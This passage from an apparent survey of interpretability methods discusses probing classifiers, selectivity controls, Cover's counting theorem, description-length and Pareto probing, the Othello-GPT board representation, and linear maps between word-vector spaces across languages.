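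The multi-layer probes also made different mistakes from the linear probe. They often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often correctly tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multi-layer probes detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and then combined them, which would mean the probes built the combined feature themselves.

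Linear probes are not always sufficient. Hewitt and Liang also asked probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. The closest counterpart to a linear probe for this task is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix. It found 89.0% of these links, against 92.3% and 93.9% for probes with one and two hidden layers. In the control task, each word always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last, and the bilinear probe's selectivity was only 6.6. A bilinear probe can therefore miss syntactic information and still have plenty of capacity to memorise.

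### Comparing layers

Considering selectivity also changes how the layers compare. Hewitt and Liang repeated the measurement on ELMo's second layer and on a version of ELMo with untrained layers on top of the trained, context-free word vectors.

| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real tags | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
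| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on the second layer are less accurate than probes on the first and barely more accurate than probes on untrained layers, but their selectivity is the highest of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there have to rely more on grammatical information.

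This explanation is plausible, but it undermines their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the same linear probe's score on random tags, which is 75.7% on the untrained layers, 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The probe is the same in each case, so the difference must come from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after an odd result. Its method, which queries a language model through a learned prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it look like the least selective probe tested, although a separate test had indicated the opposite. A word's random tag is still a function of the word, and representations contain the word. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone.

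### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe's capacity for arbitrary labels has an exact mathematical description. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels, which can be done in $2^n$ ways. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, studied how many such labellings a surface can separate. For a flat surface through the origin, and points in general position (no $d$ or fewer of them linearly dependent), the number is

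$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose a surface already separates the first $n$ points. If some separating surface passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case covers $C(n,d-1)$ labellings, and

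$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

A single point has two labellings, both separable. Starting from there, repeated use of this rule gives the sum above.

We can check the formula on the XOR example. A probe's constant term acts as an extra coordinate fixed at 1, so the four combinations of two bits are four points in three dimensions. The formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16, and the other two are XOR and its opposite.

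When $n = 2d$, the sum covers half of the binomial coefficients, and by symmetry they add up to half the total. So $C(2d,d) = 2^{2d-1}$, which is half of all labellings. In a representation space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe without a constant can therefore perfectly fit half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 8,192 points. The share it can fit drops sharply around that number, from all but about five labellings in a million at 7,800 points to only about five in a million at 8,600.

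The number of degrees of freedom sets this limit, whether the surface is flat or curved. Cover showed that a family of surfaces with $d$ degrees of freedom has a natural capacity of $2d$ points. A quadratic surface over 89 coordinates has 4,095 adjustable coefficients, so it can separate about as many arbitrary labellings as a flat surface over 4,096 coordinates. By this measure, a linear probe on a modern language model is much larger than a quadratic probe on a few dozen coordinates.

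Hewitt and Liang trained their linear probe on 950,000 words in 1,024 dimensions. The number of words was far more than twice the number of dimensions, yet the probe predicted most of the random tags correctly. This does not contradict Cover's count, which concerns perfect separation of points with independent labels. Here, all occurrences of a word shared one random tag and presumably had similar vectors. A few common words also make up much of any text, so a probe can get many tags right by memorising the tags of those words.

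### Counting the bits

If neither linearity nor the number of weights reliably measures complexity, researchers can instead measure it directly and let the probe have any architecture. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, worked out the code-length score mentioned earlier, which measures how long a message a sender needs to transmit the tags to a receiver who already has the representations.

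In the *online code*, both start with the same untrained probe and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ tags without any prediction, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both sides then train the probe on these tags and use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A tag to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

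$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the tags, $S$ for the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ tags.

For example, take 16 words that are each a noun or a verb. Without a probe the labels cost 16 bits. Suppose the probe learns the real labels quickly and random ones slowly, giving the correct label these probabilities:

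| Words sent | Probability, real labels | Cost in bits | Probability, random labels | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No probe yet | 2.0 | No probe yet | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

With enough further training, both probes might reach the same accuracy. The code is still longer for the random labels, because the probe trained on them needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

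Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending all 950,028 tags without a probe would take 5,095 kilobits (of 1,024 bits). With ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits, about a tenth of a bit per word, and the random tags took 515. On the context-free word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly, at 93.7% for real tags and 96.3% for random ones, but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors ranked the tasks wrongly in eight cases and code length in none.

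A second method, the *variational code*, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. For first-layer representations, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers with real tags, and 272 and 260 with random ones. With either code, a large nonlinear probe gives a sensible answer as long as the code counts the probe's complexity, so the probe doesn't have to be linear.

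### Accuracy against complexity

A single total doesn't show how much of the score comes from accuracy and how much from simplicity, so Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot the two against each other in *Pareto Probing*. They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both measures. The area under the resulting curve, the *hypervolume*, summarises the representation in one number, but they recommend always showing the curve as well.

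They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank or nuclear norm of its matrix. For probes of any kind, they shuffled the tags among individual words and measured how many of the shuffled tags the probe could memorise in its training data.

Pimentel and colleagues' results are a problem for anyone who wants the simplest possible probe. When they tightly limited the nuclear norm of the probe's matrix, the best word representation in all five languages they tested was a one-hot code, which has one coordinate per vocabulary word and encodes only the word's identity. Giving each English word its most common tag is already 86% accurate, so a very simple probe can do well using little more than word identity. However, the comparison may favor the one-hot code, because they trained its word vectors together with the probe but penalized only the probe's matrix.

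They conclude that part-of-speech labelling is too easy to show what a network like BERT adds. With the shuffled-tag measure of complexity, the English hypervolume was 0.79 for BERT and 0.75 for fastText, whose vectors ignore context. The gap was wider on full dependency parsing, which requires finding the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, with 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Linear probes did almost as well as multi-layer ones on the easier tasks but worse on parsing. The part-of-speech results may therefore understate how much performance is lost by restricting probes to linear ones.

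### Pruning the network instead

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) look for a low-complexity probe inside BERT. They learn which of BERT's weights to set to zero, leave the rest unchanged, and train a linear layer on top to predict the tags. The result is a deep nonlinear map from the input, but specifying which weights to remove takes only one bit per removable part.

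They compared this with a probe with one hidden layer, using the trained BERT and two partly or wholly random versions of it. Scores are in percent.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: pruning | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech: one hidden layer | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing: pruning | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
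| Dependency parsing: one hidden layer | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |

On the trained network, pruning does better in both comparisons, by about ten points on parsing. Cao and colleagues also say that pruning does worse on random networks, as a good probe should, but for parts of speech it does slightly better on both random networks.

Cao and colleagues report high accuracy on both tasks even when they choose only whether to keep each of 72 weight matrices as a whole, which takes 72 bits to specify. (The scores in the table come from a finer version that prunes individual neurons.) The hidden-layer probe's accuracy drops sharply at about 20,000 bits. These results suggest that a nonlinear map can have a far shorter description than an ordinary probe, if the description may refer to the network's own weights.

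But it does not show that pruning is simpler than a linear probe. The 72-bit figure excludes the trained linear layer on top, which both methods use. A plain linear probe is that same layer on an unpruned BERT, so it would count as zero bits by this measure, and Cao and colleagues do not report how well it performs. Pruning also changes the representation under study. Earlier work they cite made an image classifier perform new tasks just by masking its weights, so a pruned network may have learned the task during pruning. The method is still used, for instance in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

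### Ease of learning or stored structure

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that any restriction on the probe can show that a network stores grammatical structure. ("Linear" in their title refers to word order.) They trained small probes to identify a word's neighbours from that word's vector, choosing among 8,282 possible words. With vectors from BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51%. For words three places away, accuracy was almost 15%, compared with about 6% from BERT's context-free input layer.

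A probe could therefore work out the part of speech from the neighbouring words, as a separate tagger would, even if the network did not represent parts of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the *context-only hypothesis* and say that a probing study should reject it before claiming to have found linguistic structure. A comparison with random tags cannot rule out this hypothesis, because Hewitt and Liang assigned the tags without regard to context.

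They also tested whether a heavily restricted probe finds only what the network has already worked out. If so, BERT's middle layers should have the largest advantage over the input layer when the probe is most restricted. But on two tasks about grammatical relations, the input layer gave better results when the probe had few training examples (up to 1,024 on one task and 512 on the other). With very few hidden units, the two were about equal, and the middle layer did better only as hidden units were added.

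Ease of learning can also depend on trivial details. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled ELMo's context-free vectors by joining each one to a copy of itself. This adds no information and doesn't let the probe compute any new functions, since any weights on the copy could be added to those on the original. Yet with up to about 2,000 training examples, the doubled vectors outperformed ELMo's first contextual layer, which the original vectors never did. The doubled vectors' final accuracy was hardly different from that of the originals (72.9% against 72.7%).

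Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that a restricted probe estimates how easily one can learn a task from a representation, but cannot show what kind of structure the representation contains. This seems right for parts of speech, and it matches the definition of usable information, which does not refer to structure either. They could have tested their hypothesis directly by fitting an equally simple probe to the words themselves, with one coordinate for each possible word at each nearby position, but they did not.

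### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Hewitt and Liang's test is still the standard reference, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. In many recent versions of the test, however, a probe can no longer raise its test score by memorizing labels, which is what made the original informative. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples in a three-way task. Across 13 language models, average accuracy falls to 0.332, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. Even a probe with unlimited memory would score about one third, because when each example has its own random label, nothing learned in training helps on the test set.

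*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter and treats selectivity above 25% as evidence that the result does not come from the probe's capacity. If no question appears in both the training and the test data, selectivity is accuracy minus chance. Such controls can still expose errors, such as test labels leaking into training, but they cannot show that a probe is too weak to learn the task itself.

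*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) distinguishes between tasks where a control probe can score well by memorising words and tasks where it cannot. Memorisation helps when the training and test sets share words, but not in the paper's tasks on short word sequences, because no sequence appears in both sets.

A better way to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control is to first identify what a probe could exploit in the new setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a representation from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer. Representations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect the position. One control therefore gives all representations at a position the same random label, just as Hewitt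 and Liang gave all occurrences of a word the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the second control by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Besides shuffling labels, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a predictor on features of the surface text, without using any representations. This comes close to the check on the raw input that Li and colleagues require, and it could reveal when the words alone are enough to predict the labels.

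## The Othello board: a result that turned linear when the labels changed

Part of speech is an easy target for a probe, because the word alone usually settles it. The position in a board game is harder to get from the input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on nothing but lists of Othello moves, then looked for the board in its activations. A small nonlinear probe found it and a linear probe did not. (Three of the authors, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model described above.)

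In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change squares far away, and the same disc can change colour many times. The list of moves immediately shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours takes much more computation.

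The network, Othello-GPT, is a small version of the transformers used for language, with eight layers and 512 activations per move at each layer. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

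### Black, white or empty

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. They did the same for an untrained network and for a network trained on championship games, of which they had only about 140,000. The table gives the error rate in percent at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
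|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is the important control. Its activations retain some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe barely outperformed the linear probe on them. The nonlinear probe's advantage on the trained network must therefore have come from training, not from the probe working out the board by itself. Training hardly helped the linear probe, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

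Judging by its errors, the linear probe may have learned which squares were occupied but very little about the colour of the discs. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, so about 53% of squares are occupied on average. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong half as often, or 26.5% of the time. The linear probe on the untrained network had almost exactly that error rate, and the one on the best trained network was only six percentage points better.

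### Mine, theirs or empty

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from simpler features. He first looked at individual neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on black's turns when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. Describing this by colour takes two rules, but describing it from the perspective of the player about to move takes only one, that D1 is theirs and E2 is mine.

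These terms suit the task because the network predicts both players' moves, and the legal moves stay the same if you swap the colours of all the discs and whose turn it is. The network therefore doesn't need to represent which discs are black.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and fitted linear probes to the same network. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for linear probes and 98.7% for nonlinear probes on the old labels. The new probes needed about 100,000 training examples to converge. By Cover's count, a linear probe on 512 activations can fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels for only about a thousand points, so memorisation is not a plausible explanation for their accuracy.

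Their control on an untrained network is less convincing. They report an accuracy of 34% to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty" (about 47%) and much worse than the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues' linear probes scored on untrained networks. The low score probably has a cause other than missing information.

It is also unclear how much of the 99.6% required real computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer. Part of the board state is easy to get from the list of moves. If no player has had to pass, black made the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones. A linear map can therefore recover who placed each disc if the input has one coordinate for every combination of square and move number. This map would get the colour wrong only for discs that have since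 been flipped an odd number of times. Nanda and colleagues' paper does not include such a map among its baselines, although it is close to the check on the raw input that the definition of a learned world model requires.

### The product of two signs

The effect of the new labels takes only a little algebra. For an occupied square, let $c$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Let $t$ be $+1$ if it is black's turn and $-1$ if it is white's. The disc belongs to the player about to move when the two signs agree, so "mine" is the product

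$$m = c \cdot t.$$

Since $t^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides by $t$ gives $c = m \cdot t$. The four cases are:

| Mine ($m$) | Turn ($t$) | Colour ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ as two coordinates. A linear probe for $m$ reads the first coordinate, and forward R² is 1. A linear probe for $c$ has to predict it as $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$. If the four cases are equally common, $c$ is uncorrelated with both coordinates, so least squares sets $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ to zero and forward R² is 0. This is XOR again, written with signs instead of bits. The linear probe for $c$ fails even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other.

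Since $c = m$ on black's turns and $c = -m$ on white's, a linear probe for colour should work on either player's turns alone, with opposite weights for the two players. Nanda found that probes trained separately on odd and even moves were nearly perfect, and that their directions were nearly negatives of each other. The two directions cancel when a single probe has to fit all the moves.

In real games the cancellation is not quite complete. The player who just moved has just gained discs, so the player about to move probably owns fewer than half on average. A probe could therefore do better than a coin toss by guessing that discs belong to whoever moved last, which requires knowing only $t$. This may explain some of the linear colour probes' small advantage over a coin toss.

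A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1.$$

When the signs agree, $m + t$ is 2 or −2, and the formula gives 1. When they disagree, the sum is 0 and the formula gives −1. If empty squares have $m = 0$, the formula correctly gives 0 for them, so two hidden units per square are enough. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something equivalent. If so, the "essential" nonlinearity was one multiplication per square, which the probe performed.

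If the network had stored $c$ and $t$ instead, the linear results would have been reversed, with colour easy to read and ownership unreadable. A probe with a hidden layer would have done well on both labels in either case. The linear restriction was useful here because it could distinguish the two ways of storing the board, but only once someone tried both labels.

### Changing the board inside the network

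Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board that their probes found. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gave that square a different state. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from before the change. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves and the legal moves missing from them.

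The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. At the time it also seemed to support a nonlinear representation, since the edits were made using a nonlinear probe.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition at each layer,

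$$x' = x + \alpha p,$$

where $x$ is the representation, $p$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

| Change to one square | No intervention | Through the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The earlier edits are compatible with this result. When $c = m \cdot t$, the slope of $c$ with respect to $m$ is $t$, so gradient descent on the colour can change the board by moving the activations forwards or backwards along the "mine" direction. A successful edit through a nonlinear probe therefore does not show that the representation is nonlinear.

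The board explains only part of what the network does. From about move 30, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also uses simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Changing the board still works at that stage, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network still uses it. In their paper on world models, Li and colleagues treat Othello-GPT as a case where a world model only partly explains a network's behaviour.

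### Searching for a label that works

A linear probe may fail because of the labels it was trained to predict. Black and white were the obvious labels because people see the discs that way. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions, and they give a harder example. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. They see no neutral way to decide which is the natural feature.

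However, a linear probe's success means little if researchers can keep changing the labels until it succeeds. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model guards against this by restricting the labels as well as the probe, but the usual probing scores measure only the probe. Relabelling the Othello board moved the multiplication by $t$ from the probe into the preparation of the labels, where nobody counts it. Description length, as used for part-of-speech probes, has the same gap, because it counts the bits needed to send the labels but not the bits needed to choose them.

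The choice of label can also be counted in bits. Choosing between "black or white" and "mine or theirs" takes one bit. If there were 20 yes-or-no facts about the context, and the target could be multiplied by any combination of them, there would be about a million candidate labels. Naming one would take 20 bits, which is still small beside the hundreds of weights in a probe. The choice therefore adds few bits if the candidates come from a short list written down in advance, but the number of bits has no limit if the researcher can invent any label after seeing the activations.

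The worry is fairly weak for Othello. There was only one relabelling, it follows from a symmetry of the rules, and Nanda found it in the neurons before he fitted the probes. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions) that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Adding the new directions changed the predicted moves as expected.

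Even so, the right label was obvious only in hindsight. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Othello has a complete rulebook and only two players. Nobody has a list of the natural variables in a language model, so a failed linear probe there is weaker evidence that a feature is stored nonlinearly than it is in Othello.

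*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a more general version of the problem. Suppose two circuits receive two pairs of objects and compute whether both pairs match or both differ. The first circuit stores one sign for each pair, $b_1$ and $b_2$, which is $+1$ if the pair matches and $-1$ if not. The second stores $b_1$ and the product $b_1b_2$. Multiplying the second circuit's stored values recovers $b_2$, just as one recovers a disc's colour from $m$ and $t$.

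The second circuit runs the same algorithm as the first if any invertible recoding is allowed, but not if only linear ones are. Geiger and colleagues allow any invertible recoding in their definition of implementing an algorithm, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. They prefer recodings that help predict what the system will do on new inputs, which seems a better test of a label than linearity alone. "Mine" and "theirs" do well on this test because they let us predict which moves the network will choose after someone changes the board.

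### Othello in larger models

Researchers still use the game as a test case, as in *MetaOthello*, a 2026 study of multiple world models in transformers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

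Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a network arranges the whole board. They therefore compared the models with each other instead of with labels. They gave two models the same games and fitted a linear map from one model's representations to the other's, using 1,000 games as matched examples. In a second version, they found the map without matched examples. They report very similar representations across models and up to 99% accuracy without matched examples. They consider this much stronger evidence that the models learn the board than the earlier probes provided.

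Their method avoids the choice between "black" and "mine" because it fits the map without board labels. But the evidence is probably not stronger. They took the representations from the last layer, just before the model produces its move. Models that predict legal moves well must have information about those moves at that point, so their representations could align closely even if they don't share a representation of the board.

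## Word vectors, text embeddings and images: linear maps between separately trained systems

Researchers were fitting linear maps from one network's representations to another's long before Othello-GPT. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors for English, Spanish and Czech, each on text in that language alone. They found that multiplying an English word's vector by a single matrix often gave a vector close to that of its Spanish translation. Later work extended the idea to whole passages and to images. Some researchers now infer that separately trained systems arrive at the same structure, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the maps work.

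### Translating words with a matrix

Mikolov and colleagues used CBOW, a small network that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. They translated the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language with Google Translate, then used least squares to fit a matrix $W$ that maps each word's vector to the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by $W$ and picked the target-language word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. They tested this on the next 1,000 most frequent words. They removed all words with capital letters, because names are too easy to translate.

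The table gives the percentage of test words for which the first guess was right and, in brackets, the percentage for which one of the first five guesses was right.

| Direction | Similar spelling | Word counts | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13 (24) | 19 (30) | 33 (51) |
| Spanish to English | 18 (27) | 20 (30) | 35 (52) |
| English to Czech | 5 (9) | 9 (17) | 27 (47) |
| Czech to English | 7 (11) | 11 (20) | 23 (42) |

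The word-count baseline counts how often each word appears near each dictionary word, translates those dictionary words, and finds the word in the other language with the most similar counts. All the scores are somewhat too low because synonyms count as mistakes.

With several billion words of news text, the matrix ranked the correct Spanish translation first for 53% of test words and in the top five for 75%. The figure of almost 90% for the top five in the paper's abstract covers only the 54% of test words whose mapped vectors landed close to some Spanish word. Neural network classifiers did no better than the matrix.

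Part of the reason a matrix is enough may be the way the vectors are made. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, cite a proof by Levy and Goldberg that skip-gram, a close relative of CBOW, amounts to factorising a table $M$. Each entry of $M$ measures how much more often a word and a context occur together than they would by chance. So $M \approx X^\top C$, where the columns of $X$ are word vectors and those of $C$ are context vectors. Suppose that Spanish text gives the same table after translation, and that both factorisations are exact, so that $M = X^\top C = Y^\top D$. Then $C^\top X = D^\top Y$, and if the rows of $D$ are linearly independent,

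$$Y = (DD^\top)^{-1}DC^\top X.$$

A single matrix then maps one set of word vectors exactly onto the other. Real tables differ between languages, and vectors with a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce them exactly. Still, the argument is a reason to treat a successful linear map as evidence about the two bodies of text as much as about the networks.

### Restricting the map to rotations

Xing and others found in 2015 that translation improves if $W$ has to be orthogonal, meaning that it can only rotate or mirror the space. This looks like a harder optimisation problem, but it has an exact solution. Put the dictionary's source vectors in the columns of $X$ and their translations in the columns of $Y$, take the singular value decomposition

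$$YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

and set $W = UV^\top$. This is the solution to the *Procrustes problem*.

To see why it works, expand the squared error. An orthogonal matrix leaves lengths unchanged, so

$$\|WX - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top),$$

and only the last term depends on $W$. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into $\sum_i \sigma_i q_{ii}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and the $q_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of $Q = U^\top W V$. Since $Q$ is orthogonal too, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Q$ is the identity, which gives $W = UV^\top$.

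For example, suppose two source words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their translations are at (0, 2) and (−1, 0). An unrestricted matrix fits both pairs perfectly by turning the plane 90 degrees and doubling the first vector. The Procrustes solution makes the same turn but leaves out the doubling.

The orthogonal map translates better than the least-squares map even though it has only about half as many free parameters. Conneau and colleagues point out that an orthogonal map preserves every distance and dot product within the source language, so neighbouring words remain neighbours. A least-squares map may not preserve these distances, because it shrinks directions that the dictionary pairs predict poorly, which can push unrelated words together. If the true relation between two languages is close to a rotation, requiring the map to be orthogonal mostly excludes maps that fit noise in the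 dictionary.

### Translating without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues then did without the dictionary. They trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell mapped source-language vectors from target-language vectors, while adjusting $W$ to make the discriminator fail. After each update they moved $W$ back towards an orthogonal matrix. To refine the resulting rough alignment, they collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these as a dictionary, and applied the Procrustes solution.

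They also had to deal with *hubs*, words whose vectors are close to very many others and which therefore turn up as wrong translations. They replaced cosine similarity with

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y),$$

where $r_T$ and $r_S$ are a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A word in a crowded region gets a larger deduction.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 English test words that each method translated correctly on the first guess, out of 200,000 candidates. All three columns use CSLS.

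| Target language | Rotation from 5,000 dictionary words | Discriminator only | Discriminator and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 |

This is better evidence of shared structure than a map fitted to a dictionary. The method had no correct pairs to memorise, so it could only use the shapes of the two clouds of points.

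Those shapes depend heavily on the training text. For English and Italian, the dictionary method scored 44.9% with older vectors trained on web pages and 63.7% with newer ones trained on Wikipedia. Only about two points of the gain came from the newer training method. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the rest came from the similar co-occurrence statistics of the two Wikipedias, as one would expect from the factorisation argument.

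### Distant languages and mismatched text

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had left out. It compared the method with a Procrustes fit that used words spelled identically in both languages as its dictionary. The scores are the percentage of first guesses that were correct.

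| Language pair | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

The right-hand column shows that a useful rotation exists for every pair, so the zeros mean that the search failed to find it. In about one run in ten, the method did as well on Greek, Estonian and Finnish as on Turkish. More text didn't help, as a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words still gave a score of zero.

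However, even when the mapping starts from identically spelled words, the Finnish score is only a third of the Spanish one. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) directly estimated how far two spaces are from having the same distances between words, and found that the match is worse for more distantly related languages.

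Differences in training data and method can be as damaging as differences between languages. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. Without a dictionary, English–Spanish accuracy was close to zero whenever the two languages' texts came from different sources. It also fell from 81.9% to zero when they trained the English vectors with skip-gram and the Spanish ones with CBOW, although the Spanish CBOW vectors did about as well as skip-gram vectors on a Spanish word-similarity test. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) reports that small amounts of text and short training also produce mismatched spaces.

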